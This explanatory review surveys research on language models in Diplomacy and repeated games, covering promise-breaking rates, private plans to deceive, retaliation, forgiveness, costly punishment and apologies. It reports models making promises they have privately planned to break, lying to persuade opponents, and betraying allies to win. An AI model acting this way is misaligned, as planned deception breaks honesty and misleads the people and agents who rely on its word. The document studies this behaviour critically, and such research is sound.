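In the examples, human players hedged, teased each other and returned to old agreements. One wrote, "lol, as I said in the beginning, I expected nothing from you". The models were more assertive and tended to express friendliness through stock phrases about continuing to work together.

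Li and colleagues collected 18,420 human messages from phases in which players gained centres and trained each model on them. The models' messages then became somewhat more like human ones, especially in rapport, compliments and apologies. The models still had difficulty expressing personal thoughts and reassurance.

It isn't clear that these two gaps would hurt a model's results. When Li and colleagues controlled for how much players wrote, those who offered more reassurance or personal thoughts tended to gain slightly fewer centres, while rapport and talk about moves were still associated with gains. Reassurance is also an ambiguous sign of loyalty. Niculae and colleagues found that human players became more positive just before they betrayed a friend, so a model that learned to sound more reassuring might only make its intentions harder to judge.

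In Li and colleagues' study, the models replied to single messages and never played a full game. The results describe how small models talk to a partner, but they don't show whether a model that apologises or builds rapport is more likely to keep its promises.

### Rankings since the tournament

Later rankings include newer models. CodeSOTA's *Diplomacy Arena*, an undated listing of results for 15 models, puts Google's Gemini 3 Pro first:

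| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% |
| o3 | 58% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55% |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 54% |
| GLM-4.6 | 53% |
| Kimi-K2 | 53% |
| Hermes 4 405B | 49% |
| o4-mini | 45% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 41% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 38% |
| GPT-5 nano | 33% |
| AFM-4.5B | 31% |

Claude was far behind in 2025, but two Claude models are now close to the top. They may have become more willing to betray, better at tactics or better at choosing allies, but the listing doesn't show why they improved. Llama 4 Maverick has fallen further behind o3, from about two points in Duffy and colleagues' benchmark to 20 percentage points in the listing. The two scales differ, but Llama may have been able to exploit weak neighbours and had more trouble with strong ones.

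By December 2026 this list was out of date, since all its models came out in 2025 or earlier. Newer models have worked together to deceive opponents in other games. Patel (2026), in *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, had models play Blood on the Clocktower, in which a secret evil team tries to kill the good players before they can identify and execute its leader. He describes the models carrying out inventive schemes in secret and bluffing on the spot, though he finds limits in their long-term strategy. But the game's rules assign the teams, so an evil player who lies to a good one isn't betraying an ally.

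## How often do the models break promises, and is it deliberate?

Duffy and colleagues also counted how often four models broke their promises, with each model playing France in eight games. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke the smallest share, 35.2% on average, and Kimi-K2 broke the largest, 51.2%. These figures may include unintentional failures, because a model can also break a promise by writing a faulty order or giving no useful order at all.

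### How the researchers counted

One copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o read France's messages, marked any promises and sorted them into four types. When it found several, the researchers kept the one it was most confident about. A second copy compared that promise with France's next orders and judged whether France had kept it.

Both copies used broad definitions, which Duffy and colleagues give in their preprint. Phrases such as "Let's" and "We should" counted as implicit agreements, so a suggestion could be treated as a promise. France broke a promise if it attacked the partner, supported someone else's attack or failed to give the help it had offered.

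The table shows what share of each type of promise each model broke. The figures in brackets show what share of the model's promises were of that type. Neutrality means staying out of a conflict, and defence covers non-aggression pacts and offers of protection.

| Model | Neutrality | Defence | Joint attack | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.4% (41.8%) | 18.9% (14.7%) | 59.8% (25.2%) | 65.8% (18.3%) |
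| Qwen3 | 25.3% (48.8%) | 34.1% (7.9%) | 62.3% (25.6%) | 74.4% (17.7%) |
| Mistral Small | 23.2% (31.9%) | 28.7% (27.8%) | 78.1% (5.4%) | 76.0% (35.0%) |
| Kimi-K2 | 29.9% (30.4%) | 49.3% (13.3%) | 61.6% (47.9%) | 71.8% (8.4%) |

All four models broke about 60% to 78% of their promises of support and joint attack, but kept most of their promises of neutrality. Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models understand how much each promise would restrict them, so they opportunistically offer the ones they can easily keep and break the most restrictive ones. The models also broke more promises to their immediate neighbours, who are early allies and later rivals.

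Passive play would produce much the same table. A unit that holds its position automatically keeps a promise of neutrality and breaks a promise to join an attack. Before the researchers rewrote its instructions, Mistral Small ordered its units to hold 58.9% of the time, and it also broke the largest share of its attack promises. Distance also makes some neutrality promises easy to keep, since France can hardly attack Turkey in 1902.

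Promises of peace are therefore better evidence, because France usually has to do something to break them. Kimi-K2 broke about half of its defence promises and Gemini less than a fifth, though they broke promises of joint attacks at almost the same rate. Kimi-K2 also promised joint attacks nearly twice as often, but that explains little of the overall difference, because Kimi-K2 would still have broken about 48% of its promises if it had made the same mix as Gemini. Most of the difference comes from Kimi-K2 attacking or undermining powers it had promised to leave alone, much as it invaded Italy after Italy had met all its demands.

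### A promise that fails by mistake

Suppose France has an army in Burgundy, Germany has one in the Ruhr and an English fleet holds Belgium. France promises to support the German army into Belgium. It might then give any of these orders:

| Order for the French army in Burgundy | What happens in Belgium |
|---|---|
| Support the German army's move from the Ruhr to Belgium | Germany attacks with 2 against 1 and takes it |
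| Support the German army in the Ruhr | Germany attacks with 1 against 1 and fails |
| Move to Belgium | France and Germany each attack with 1, and both fail |

The second order is a slip. It leaves out the destination, so it tells the French army to help Germany defend the Ruhr. The rules allow this, but the support has no effect because the German army is trying to leave. With the third order, France tries to take Belgium for itself. Belgium stays English either way, and the judge could mark both orders as broken promises, although France was trying to keep its word with the second order.

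Such slips are quite likely. The game software rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders, and only about half of their orders to support a move succeeded. The instructions list possible supports only for a model's own units. The model has to work out for itself how it can support another power's units, so a promised support is one of the harder orders to write.

I doubt mistakes explain most of the broken promises, though.

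If promised orders were rejected no more often than other orders, rejections would account for at most 14 of those 60 to 78 percentage points. Support orders fail more often than that, but a correctly ordered support can fail because an enemy cuts it, which doesn't break a promise.

The judges are a further source of error. The researchers had three copies of GPT-4o, set to different levels of randomness, assess the same 50 messages. The copies agreed 84% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.5. Kappa compares the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, *p*ₑ:

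κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

With observed agreement (*p*ₒ) at 0.84, a kappa of 0.5 implies that chance alone would give 68% agreement, so the judges got halfway from chance to perfect agreement. They were also copies of one model, so they could all misread a message in the same way. When experts checked software that did a similar job in the study of CICERO's games, only about half of the broken commitments it flagged were genuine.

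The percentages are therefore rough. They also aren't comparable to the 1.5% reported for people, which is a share of all messages rather than of promises. The difference between Kimi-K2 and Gemini on promises of peace is harder to dismiss, because the same judges assessed both.

None of this shows what a model intended. The second judge could label a breach as opportunistic, strategic, chaotic or forced by an immediate threat to survival, but Duffy and colleagues give no totals for these labels. The judge's instructions also left out the intentions that each model recorded before giving its orders.

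### Comparing private plans with public promises

To judge whether a betrayal was deliberate, researchers need to know what the agent planned when it made the promise. People can report this themselves, as the players in *It Takes Two to Lie* did when they labelled 17,289 messages. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that CICERO generally would not lie about its plans, because its software tied its messages to them. The evidence for general-purpose models includes o3's diary from a single game, in which it admitted to deliberate betrayal.

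Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, tested the question under controlled conditions. Groups of five agents played six simple games for ten rounds each, and every round went like this:

1. Each agent privately stated what it planned to do and what it would announce.
2. The agents announced their intended actions to the group, one after another.
3. Having heard all the announcements, each agent privately chose its real action.
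4. The agents saw the results and rated one another's trustworthiness from 1 to 5. They received these ratings when they made their next plan.

An agent broke a promise if it announced one action and then took another. The researchers counted the break as planned if the agent had privately intended the action it took, and as impulsive if it had privately intended to do what it announced.

In the diner's dilemma, for example, five diners split the bill equally. An expensive dish is worth $10 to the diner and costs $8, and a cheap one is worth $5 and costs $2. Ordering the expensive dish gives a diner $5 more enjoyment but adds only $1.20 to their share of the bill, so each diner gains $3.80 by ordering it, whatever the others do. But if everyone orders it, each ends up with $2, compared with $3 if everyone orders the cheap dish. A selfish agent has reason to promise to order the cheap dish,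 hope that the others do the same, and then order the expensive one.

The next table shows how often agents broke their announcements when all five used the same model. The figures in brackets, calculated from the published results, give the share of these breaches that the agents had planned.

| Game | What creates the temptation | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
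| Diner's dilemma | Everyone shares the bill | 96.7% (100%) | 26.7% (98%) | 98.4% (100%) |
| El Farol bar | Going out pays only if fewer than half go | 49.3% (32%) | 36.6% (74%) | 98.6% (100%) |
| Tragedy of the commons | Overfishing leaves everyone with nothing | 74.2% (54%) | 53.8% (89%) | 10.1% (28%) |
| Volunteer's dilemma | One player must give up $1 or everyone loses $5 | 29.2% (4%) | 61.9% (44%) | 65.7% (87%) |
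| Public goods | Players share a pool that others fill | 25.5% (92%) | 19.8% (92%) | 87.6% (95%) |
| Weakest link | The lowest effort sets everyone's reward | 15.3% (76%) | 0% | 25.0% (75%) |

In the three conditions with the most broken announcements, agents had planned nearly all of the breaches. This is good evidence that current models can make a promise while stating privately that they will break it. The planned share was not this high in every condition, however. The paper's introduction puts it above 96% for GPT-5.2 in the El Farol game, but the detailed results show only about a third.

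No model was consistently honest or dishonest across the games. Claude kept all 1,000 of its announcements in the weakest-link game but broke most of those it made in the volunteer's dilemma. Its perfect record is weak evidence of commitment, because players in the weakest-link game have no incentive to break their word. If the other four players put in full effort, a player who puts in less earns less.

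The "impulsive" label may also be misleading. In the volunteer's dilemma, GPT-5.2 often made a sincere announcement, then acted differently after hearing the other agents' announcements. It is reasonable for an agent that has offered to volunteer to drop out when it hears that others will do it. This is opportunistic calculation in the sense used here, because the agent chooses again when it learns something new. GPT-5.2 broke 10% of its announcements in the first round of this game and about a third in later rounds.

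The experiment's design also contributes to the high planned shares. The instructions told each agent to maximise its outcome and asked separately what it would do and what it would say, which suggests that the two might differ. The software then showed the agent its plan before it made its announcement and again before it acted, so a broken promise would look premeditated even if the agent was only staying consistent with its earlier text. Shi and colleagues caution that a written plan may not reflect the process that produced the action.

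### Broken announcements that hurt nobody

Llama agents broke almost all their announcements in the diner's dilemma, but they announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one. The five Llama agents averaged $2.99 each, while five GPT-5.2 agents, which all ordered the expensive dish, got $2 each. In the El Farol game, the Llama agents nearly always announced that they would go out and then stayed at home, perhaps to keep the others away. Since all five did this, the bar stayed empty and they earned nothing.

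An agent can also become more honest without becoming more cooperative. In the diner's dilemma, Claude acted against all of its announcements in the first round but only 6% in the second. It kept ordering the expensive dish but stopped promising not to, so its average payoff stayed at $2.

Claude behaved differently in the public goods game, where each player had five tokens and the experimenters multiplied the pool by 1.5. The share of announcements it broke fell from 100% to 8% over the ten rounds, and its average payoff rose from 5 to 6.07, so each agent was contributing about two tokens by the end. GPT-5.2 became just as honest but ended up contributing almost nothing. Claude got back only 0.3 tokens in the same round for each one it contributed, so contributing was a sacrifice in the short run. But the instructions didn't say how many rounds there would be, so a calculating agent could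 still have hoped for something in return later.

Llama did badly when grouped with other models. In the diner's dilemma, a lone Llama agent that announced first averaged $0.82 among four GPT-5.2 agents, who got $2.37 each, and $0.02 among four Claude agents, who got $2.62 each. Shi and colleagues argue that Llama treated the others' announcements as commitments, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treated announcements as non-binding.

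The detailed results only partly fit this explanation. The GPT-5.2 agents broke 79% of their announcements in these groups, while the Claude agents broke 14%. Llama lost more to the Claude agents, who mostly announced their selfish choice openly, than to the GPT-5.2 agents, who usually lied about it. Trusting false promises therefore can't be the whole explanation, and Llama may have had a stronger habit of ordering cheaply.

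### Promises broken without comment

An earlier experiment, reported in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), reached a different result on how deliberate the broken promises are. It gave nine models the same six games, but for only one round. The researchers assigned the promises by telling each model what it and the others had publicly announced, then asked what it would actually do.

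The models broke these promises in 56.6% of scenarios. GPT-5.1 read the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises and scored how far each model acknowledged that it was breaking its promise. For most models, the reasoning showed little or no sign of this awareness in the majority of cases. The researchers concluded that the models were mainly pursuing the best payoff without reflecting on the promise, and that deliberate deception was less common.

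The results of the two experiments are compatible. In one, agents had to state a plan and an announcement before acting, which gave them a place to record an intention to deceive. In the other, agents were assigned a promise and asked only for brief reasoning. Breaking that promise can't be deliberate betrayal by the definition used here, because the agents didn't make it. Together, the experiments suggest that a model can plan a deception when prompted to plan, and can otherwise ignore a promise altogether. A Diplomacy partner would find it hard to tell a planned deception from an ignored promise.

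In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, models broke their promises 72.9% of the time when they could gain from it without harming the group, but 38.4% of the time when the profitable choice would harm the group. Some of that difference is because the games offered different opportunities. It also suggests that the models were reluctant to harm others, though not necessarily to break promises.

### Do promises restrain the models at all?

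Testing whether a promise restrains an agent requires knowing what the agent would have done without it. The closest evidence from Diplomacy is a comparison of games with and without messages, in which o3's lead over Kimi-K2 was 3.1 points without messages and 0.65 with them. Duffy and colleagues suggest that obligations to its allies held o3 back.

Kimi-K2's record gives that reading some support. Making promises would barely restrict a model that broke half of them, so messages would mainly slow down a rival that kept its word. But the researchers tracked promises for only four models, and o3 was not one of them. In the 2025 tournament, it won by deceiving its allies.

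The narrowing could also be due to chance. The *p*-values for the two leads, 0.021 and 0.79, imply standard errors of about 1.3 points without messages and 2.4 with them. The lead shrank by 2.45 points, and the standard error of that change is about √(1.3² + 2.4²) = 2.7. A change that large would arise by chance more than a third of the time.

Each model's score would help explain a real change. If promises held o3 back, its score should rise without messages. Kimi-K2's score should fall if it depended on threats. Even if o3 spared its allies, it might still have been calculating, since having an ally on one border lets it send units to another.

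The harness already allows a more direct test, because it can replay a single turn between 30 and 120 times while changing one thing. Duffy and colleagues used this to compare instructions and methods of persuasion. Researchers could take a turn on which France can safely seize an ally's centre, then replay it with and without France's promise of peace in the record. If France attacks equally often in both versions, the promise made no difference to whether it attacked.

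## Do betrayed models retaliate at their own expense?

Duffy and colleagues counted the promises that models broke in Diplomacy, but they didn't measure how the victims later treated the powers that had betrayed them. Their records of how the models rated one another and how hostile their messages were provide some indirect evidence. Researchers measure retaliation directly in simpler games, where they can stage a single betrayal and watch the response.

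### Enemies in Diplomacy

As a model gained supply centres, it appeared to rate the other powers lower, which fits calculation better than a grudge. But Duffy and colleagues are inconsistent about who gave the low ratings. In the text, they write that a chart shows other players rating a growing power lower, but in the chart's caption they write that the growing power rates the others lower. A second chart, which compares the ratings in both directions, supports the caption.

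If the text is right instead, the hostility comes from the weaker powers, and the cause could be fear or a grudge. Suppose Germany has grown to ten centres by taking four from Austria and none from France, which also borders it. Both neighbours have reason to fear Germany, but only Austria has a grievance. Fear is enough to explain the hostility if both call Germany an enemy, but a grudge becomes more likely if only Austria does. Duffy and colleagues report averages over all the other powers, so their results can't be used to tell these cases apart.

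Duffy and colleagues used an off-the-shelf emotion classifier to score the hostility of four models' messages over 20 games each. Qwen3 became more hostile as the game went on, Kimi-K2 started high and levelled off, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Small stayed mild throughout. For every model except Mistral Small, hostility rose as the average relationship between the powers got worse, with correlations of about −0.75 to −0.93. But hostility also rose with the number of units a model controlled, so the hostile language too may reflect ambition more than resentment.

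In one message from these games, a model does name its betrayer. When Kimi-K2's Turkey surrendered to o3's Russia and passed on intelligence about Italy, it also accused Italy of betraying their "Mediterranean partnership" and pointed out that Italy had only a fleet and an army to face Austria. Passing on the intelligence may therefore have been partly revenge. If so, Turkey sacrificed nothing for it, since it was already beaten.

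To find a grudge in Diplomacy, researchers would have to compare the orders a victim gives against its betrayer with those it gives against an equally dangerous neighbour that kept its word. The averages for labels and messages don't allow this comparison, and neither do two-player games, where the betrayer is the only possible target.

### A single betrayal in ten rounds

Two-player games show more clearly whether a model loses points by retaliating. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, had OpenAI's GPT-4 play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. They wrote out the payoffs as rules and called the two choices F and J, so that words such as "cooperate" wouldn't influence the model. Before each round, they added the earlier results to the prompt.

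One of GPT-4's opponents was a simple program that defected (refused to cooperate) in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 never cooperated with it again. The result held when the researchers changed the order or labels of the options, or replaced points with dollars or coins.

GPT-4 probably lost no points by doing this, even though it looks like a grudge and is exactly how a grim-trigger player would behave. In the repeated game between Austria and Italy described earlier, each gets 6 points a round if both cooperate, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 8. Against a partner who cooperates for nine rounds whatever happens, defecting earns 72 points, compared with 54 for forgiving.

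Nobody had told GPT-4 that its partner would keep cooperating and never retaliate, but it could soon see this from the earlier rounds. In another version, Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 that the other player would defect once and then cooperate. GPT-4 still defected in all ten rounds, which earned it the most points. They point out that defecting throughout can also be the best choice when both players know the number of rounds.

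They then told GPT-4 that the other player sometimes made mistakes. This time GPT-4 started cooperating again in round three, as tit-for-tat would after a defection in round one, since it retaliates in round two and then cooperates. The partner's behaviour hadn't changed, so GPT-4 would still have scored more by defecting. With the payoffs above, defecting in the last eight rounds earns 64 points, compared with 48 for cooperating.

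So GPT-4 did worse by forgiving in this experiment. People also forgive more readily when a harm was unintentional, and GPT-4 may have picked up that habit from human writing. It may also have been following the standard advice for the prisoner's dilemma to be more forgiving when players make errors.

*Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a reason to take the second explanation seriously. Models in that study described tit-for-tat as a common strategy that tends to work well. GPT-4o recognised the repeated prisoner's dilemma from its description alone. In a modified version of the game, it got some of the payoffs wrong because it assumed that a defector still went free, as in the usual story. A model that recognises the game may be repeating textbook advice, in which case its play would be a poor guide to how it treats a betrayer in a less familiar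 setting.

*GPT in Game Theory Experiments* (2023) also found that in five-round games, GPT rarely returned to cooperation after both players had defected, whether the researchers had told it to be selfish or to care about fairness. But in a game that short, a player that tries cooperating again has little time to make up the loss if the other player keeps defecting.

### When the game is about to end

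Later models differ widely in how readily they forgive. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which language models made nearly 32,000 decisions. Most of the tournaments matched one model from OpenAI and one from Google against ten simple programs, including tit-for-tat and grim trigger. The more advanced pair was GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku joined them in the last tournament.

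Each player got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 5 and the other got nothing. Before every move, the researchers gave the model these payoffs, its record against the current opponent and the chance that the match would end after that round. They told it to maximise its total score and to explain its reasoning before choosing.

They set the chance of ending at 10%, 25% or 75%, which changes what a calculating player should do. With these payoffs, and with *d* as the chance of another round, cooperating with a grim-trigger player is worth 3/(1 − *d*) points on average, and defecting is worth 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). The table compares these values, leaving out the tournaments' limit of 30 rounds per match, with how often the two models cooperated against all opponents:

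| Chance of ending after each round | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 14 | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 12 | 8 | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 4 | 5.3 | 2% | 96% |

At 75%, a calculating player no longer has a reason to cooperate, even if its partner is certain to punish defection. A player committed to cooperation should keep cooperating some way past that point. Gemini almost entirely stopped cooperating, as a calculating player would, while GPT-4o mini cooperated more than ever.

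GPT-4o mini's persistence hurt its results. After each of the five phases, high-scoring strategies gained copies and low-scoring ones lost them. GPT-4o mini was gone by the third phase, while Gemini went from two of the 24 places to 16.

This might be commitment, or GPT-4o mini might have overlooked the 75% or given it too little weight. Its moves would look the same either way. In one explanation it mentioned the figure, then chose to cooperate because this could build trust if the game continued. Payne and Alloui-Cros had two other models label a sample of the explanations. Only ten of GPT-4o mini's from this tournament received an agreed label for whether they mentioned how long the match might last, and three of those ten did mention it.

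Gemini's reasoning appears to have affected its choices. In one of the rare cases where it cooperated in the 75% tournament, it miscalculated the expected length of a match as four rounds instead of 1.33. It then argued for cooperation on the grounds that several rounds remained, which would have been sensible if its estimate had been correct.

### Who forgives a betrayal?

Payne and Alloui-Cros also measured how often each model cooperated in the round after it had cooperated and its opponent had defected:

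| Model | 10% chance of ending | 25% | 75% | 10%, last tournament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 15.5% | 18.5% | 16.7% | 47.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.4% | 1.7% | 0% | 9.1% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | – | – | – | 62.6% |

Gemini nearly always retaliated. GPT-4o mini forgave more often, though its figure for matches with a 75% chance of ending appears to rest on only about six betrayals. Claude was the most forgiving, but it played only in matches with a 10% chance of ending, so the tournaments don't show whether it would be as forgiving in shorter ones.

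Gemini forgave less often as the matches got shorter, but this is weak evidence of revenge, because a vengeful player and a calculating one should both defect after a betrayal when the match is likely to end soon.

Retaliating in a long match can lower a player's own score, because it may forfeit many rounds of cooperation. Suppose two players keep defecting against each other, and one considers offering peace by cooperating once. It loses a point in that round, since it gets nothing instead of 1. If the other player responds, both then get 3 a round instead of 1. If the match has a 10% chance of ending after each round, they can expect nine more rounds after the offer, so peace would gain each of them 18 points on average. The offer is then worth making if its chance of success is above one in eighteen. With a 25% chance of ending, the chance of success has to be above one in six, and with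 a 75% chance of ending, the offer isn't worth making even if it is certain to succeed.

In the 10% tournament, Gemini cooperated after 8.3% of the rounds in which both players had defected, and GPT-4o mini after 8.9%. These low rates may overstate how stubbornly the models passed up the large gains from peace, because they combine all opponents, including grim trigger, which never cooperates again once its opponent defects. One long match against it adds many rounds of mutual defection to the total, and a sensible player would stop offering peace after the first few attempts failed. Grudges that hurt the player holding them would be easier to identify in matches against tit-for-tat, which always cooperates in the round after its opponent does.

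Claude cooperated after 39.7% of such rounds. Its forgiveness may also have been good strategy, because the matches were long and Claude remained competitive. It finished with five of the 20 places, compared with six for Gemini and three for GPT-4o mini.

How often a model forgives also depends heavily on its opponents. GPT-4o mini forgave 15.5% of betrayals in one tournament and 47.3% in another, although the chance of the game ending was the same in both. Its opponents in the second tournament were two other language models, a program that tried to infer its opponent's strategy, and a program that moved at random.

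In another tournament, the researchers kept putting a random player back into the population, and Gemini's forgiveness rate rose from 3.4% to 11%. They suggest that Gemini learned to forgive random defections, but the models carried no memory between matches. It seems more likely that Gemini met more opponents whose records were mixed enough to make forgiveness look worthwhile.

The written explanations also suggest that the models may have retaliated out of calculation rather than a feeling of betrayal. Payne and Alloui-Cros expected a defection to make a model think harder about its opponent, as they believe it would for a person. Instead, the models discussed their opponents slightly less often after a defection than after cooperation. Gemini did so in 70% of explanations after a defection and 79% after cooperation, and OpenAI's models in 85% and 87%. Someone who felt betrayed would probably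 want to know what the other player meant by defecting, but a model that had already calculated that it should defect would have little need to ask.

Gemini retaliated 97% of the time when its explanation discussed the opponent and 85% when it didn't. OpenAI's models retaliated 76% of the time when their explanations discussed the opponent and 0% when they didn't, though the 0% comes from only about 23 cases. If their retaliation were an automatic reaction to being hurt, it should have appeared in at least some of those cases.

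### Paying to punish in a single meeting

The clearest test of whether agents will punish at their own expense is a single meeting, where punishing can bring no later benefit. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Outraged AI*, ran such a test with 1,017 people and 4,068 agents based on four language models. One player divided 30 points with another. An observer with 10 points could then wipe out the divider's earnings by giving up a set number of points, which varied from 0 to 9. The game was anonymous and nobody met again, so an observer who cared only about its own points would never give any up.

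OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek's R1 punished far more often than people did. The odds that o3-mini would punish were about 12 times a person's, and the odds for R1 were about 45 times a person's. If people punished half the time, o3-mini would punish about 92% of the time and R1 about 98%.

People punished more as the split became more unfair, and less as the cost of punishing rose. The models followed something closer to a fixed rule, rarely punishing an equal split but punishing one of 16 to 14 almost as readily as one of 20 to 10. The cost also affected them less than it did people. o3-mini and R1, which reason before answering, took more account of the cost than the other two models. GPT-3.5 punished more as the cost rose, which looks more like confusion than anger.

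On its face, this meets two of the conditions for an emotional commitment. The models punished at a net loss, and they often continued when punishment became more expensive. Liu and colleagues also asked participants to rate their feelings before choosing. The worse o3-mini rated its feelings, the more likely it was to punish (a correlation of −0.73, compared with −0.19 for people). A higher price weakened the path from unfairness through negative feelings to punishment in people, but strengthened it in the two reasoning models.

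But asking for the ratings also changed the behaviour the researchers were trying to explain. When they left out the question about feelings in a second experiment, both people and models punished less. The question increased punishment more in three of the models than in people, and by about as much in o3-mini as in people. Once a model has written that an unfair split makes it feel terrible, punishing the divider is the choice consistent with what it wrote. Shi and colleagues' agents may have stuck to their written plans for the same reason.

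The punisher in this game was also a bystander, so the experiment doesn't show how a model treats someone who has wronged it. And points have no value to a model unless its instructions give them one, so a model that gives up nine points may not be making the sacrifice a person would make if the points were worth money. Sacrifices are easier to interpret in Diplomacy, where the instructions make supply centres the model's goal.

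In the ultimatum game, the victim punishes an unfair offer by turning down its own share. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) offered models every possible unfair split of several sums of money, and each model answered with one word, accept or reject.

The researchers induced different emotional states in the models before making the offers. Most models rejected more offers when sad or disgusted than when neutral, as people do. The payoffs were the same in every state, so they don't explain the difference. The researchers suggest that the models may have learned this pattern from the many published studies of the game. Because the researchers induced the emotions, this result doesn't show that an unfair offer makes a model angry.

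In these well-known games, models will punish unfairness even when doing so leaves them worse off. But Kimi-K2, playing Turkey, complied with o3 in its last turns, after o3 had betrayed it. Those turns were closer to a single meeting than most of Diplomacy is. One game is weak evidence, but it suggests that laboratory results may not carry over to a long negotiation.

### Can others see retaliation coming?

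A player's willingness to retaliate deters betrayal only if others expect it. Gemini retaliated so reliably in the prisoner's dilemma that an opponent who knew its record would have had good reason not to betray it in a long match. But every match started with no history, so a new opponent could learn this only by defecting. Diplomacy players have more information, since they can see one another's earlier orders and exchange messages.

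Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, studied how newer models use a record of what their opponents said and did. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival states in 21 simulated nuclear crises. Each turn, a leader announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The software showed each model what its opponent had announced and done over the last five turns.

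The software also kept a separate "betrayal memory" of the worst cases, in which a nuclear action had gone far beyond the announcement. The weight of each betrayal faded by about 15% a turn, leaving about a fifth after ten turns. Payne based this on research into human memory. Because the software reminded models of old betrayals, a model bringing one up late in a game is not evidence of a grudge.

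The models used these records mainly to judge how far to believe their opponents and to predict what they would do next. Claude concluded from two empty nuclear threats that GPT-5.2 was a habitual bluffer. In another game, it noted that GPT-5.2 had sent deceptive signals in four of the last five turns, but judged that GPT-5.2 really was determined to hold the territory. Claude then threatened a strategic nuclear strike, which it described as its best chance of making GPT-5.2 reconsider. The threat was a response to repeated deception, but Claude justified it by what it hoped to achieve.

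GPT-5.2 showed even less offence. When Claude repeatedly went further than it had announced, GPT-5.2 attributed this to "poor self-calibration", as if Claude couldn't judge or control its own actions. Payne argues that Claude did this deliberately. It had kept its word when the stakes were low, which made its later announcements easier to believe.

These records were a poor guide when an opponent changed its behaviour. GPT-5.2 often made threats it didn't fully carry out, and Gemini learned to discount them. In one game with a deadline, Gemini noted that after so many false alarms, a real strike might go unnoticed. It still predicted only another nuclear threat, and GPT-5.2 went much further. A model that had put up with several betrayals in Diplomacy could also surprise its partners by retaliating, and until then they would have had no reason to stop betraying it.

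## What restores trust between agents after a betrayal?

A betrayer who wants its victim back as an ally usually starts with an apology. A player planning a second attack can apologize just as easily, so the victim needs a way to tell which apologies are sincere. Research suggests that people judge an apology's sincerity by what the apologizer gave up to make it.

### What an apology has to cost

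Ohtsubo and Watanabe (2009), in *Do Sincere Apologies Need to Be Costly?*, worked out when a price can separate sincere apologies from false ones. Suppose Italy has betrayed Austria and now says sorry. Let *g* be what Italy gained from the betrayal, *c* what each further round of cooperation is worth to Italy, *w* the chance of another round and *a* the cost of the apology. An Italy that wants to cooperate can expect *w*/(1 − *w*) more rounds, so saving the alliance is worth *c* × *w*/(1 − *w*) to it. An Italy that only wants to exploit Austria once more won't pay more than *g*, because that is all a second betrayal would bring. Austria can therefore trust an apology whose cost satisfies

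*g* < *a* < *c* × *w*/(1 − *w*)

If the betrayal gained Italy 3 points, a round of cooperation is worth 1 and *w* is 0.9, the upper limit is 9. An apology in which Italy gives up 4 points is then believable, since only a sincere Italy would make it. If *w* falls to 0.7, the upper limit drops to about 2.3, less than the 3 points Italy gained, so no apology would be believable. Late in a game of Diplomacy, a betrayer who wants peace may have no way to prove it.

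Ohtsubo and Watanabe then ran three experiments. In the first, participants imagined receiving an apology with or without a gift. A gift benefits the victim, which could explain a warmer response, so the second experiment used sacrifices that gave the victim nothing, such as cancelling a part-time job to apologise sooner. In the third, participants were told that a partner, who was fictitious, had given them only 200 of 1,000 yen and then apologised, in some cases paying a fee to send the message. In all three experiments, people judged the costly apology more sincere. In the third, those whose partner had paid to apologise also tended not to send a complaint when they had the chance.

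Participants in the third experiment had no further dealings with the partner, so they weren't holding back to protect later gains. Ohtsubo and Watanabe left out repeated rounds for this reason. In repeated games, a player may forgive simply because they expect to gain from it, and three earlier experiments with such games had produced conflicting results on whether free apologies work.

Ohtsubo and Watanabe also separate believing an apology from forgiving the offender. An apology that costs the offender little may be enough to win forgiveness when the victim has much to gain from the relationship and little to lose. In *Apology Cost Is More Strongly Associated With Perceived Sincerity Than Forgiveness*, Ohtsubo and Higuchi tried to replicate an earlier finding that a costly apology for an unintended harm seemed more sincere but won no more forgiveness. They did not replicate it, but cost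 was still more strongly associated with sincerity than with forgiveness.

### Turkey apologises to six enemies

Duffy and colleagues ran the only controlled test of apologies in Diplomacy. They set up a position in spring 1920 in which all six other powers rated Turkey as an enemy, and gave Turkey one negotiation phase to change their minds. In instructions printed in their preprint, they told the model playing Turkey that it still held four centres, that the other powers had been trying to destroy it for the entire game, and that those powers would expect manipulation. They also assigned the model a method of persuasion, such as reason or a sincere apology.

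DeepSeek's R1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini took turns as the persuader, each with 20 trials per method. Mistral Small played the other six powers. An attempt succeeded if a power changed its label for Turkey from "enemy" to anything better, including "unfriendly".

Duffy and colleagues report that apologising and lying both worked much better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy, whose success rates were too low to distinguish from zero. Lying succeeded 11% of the time. R1 and Gemini were the best persuaders, while GPT-4.1 mini persuaded hardly any other agents with these methods.

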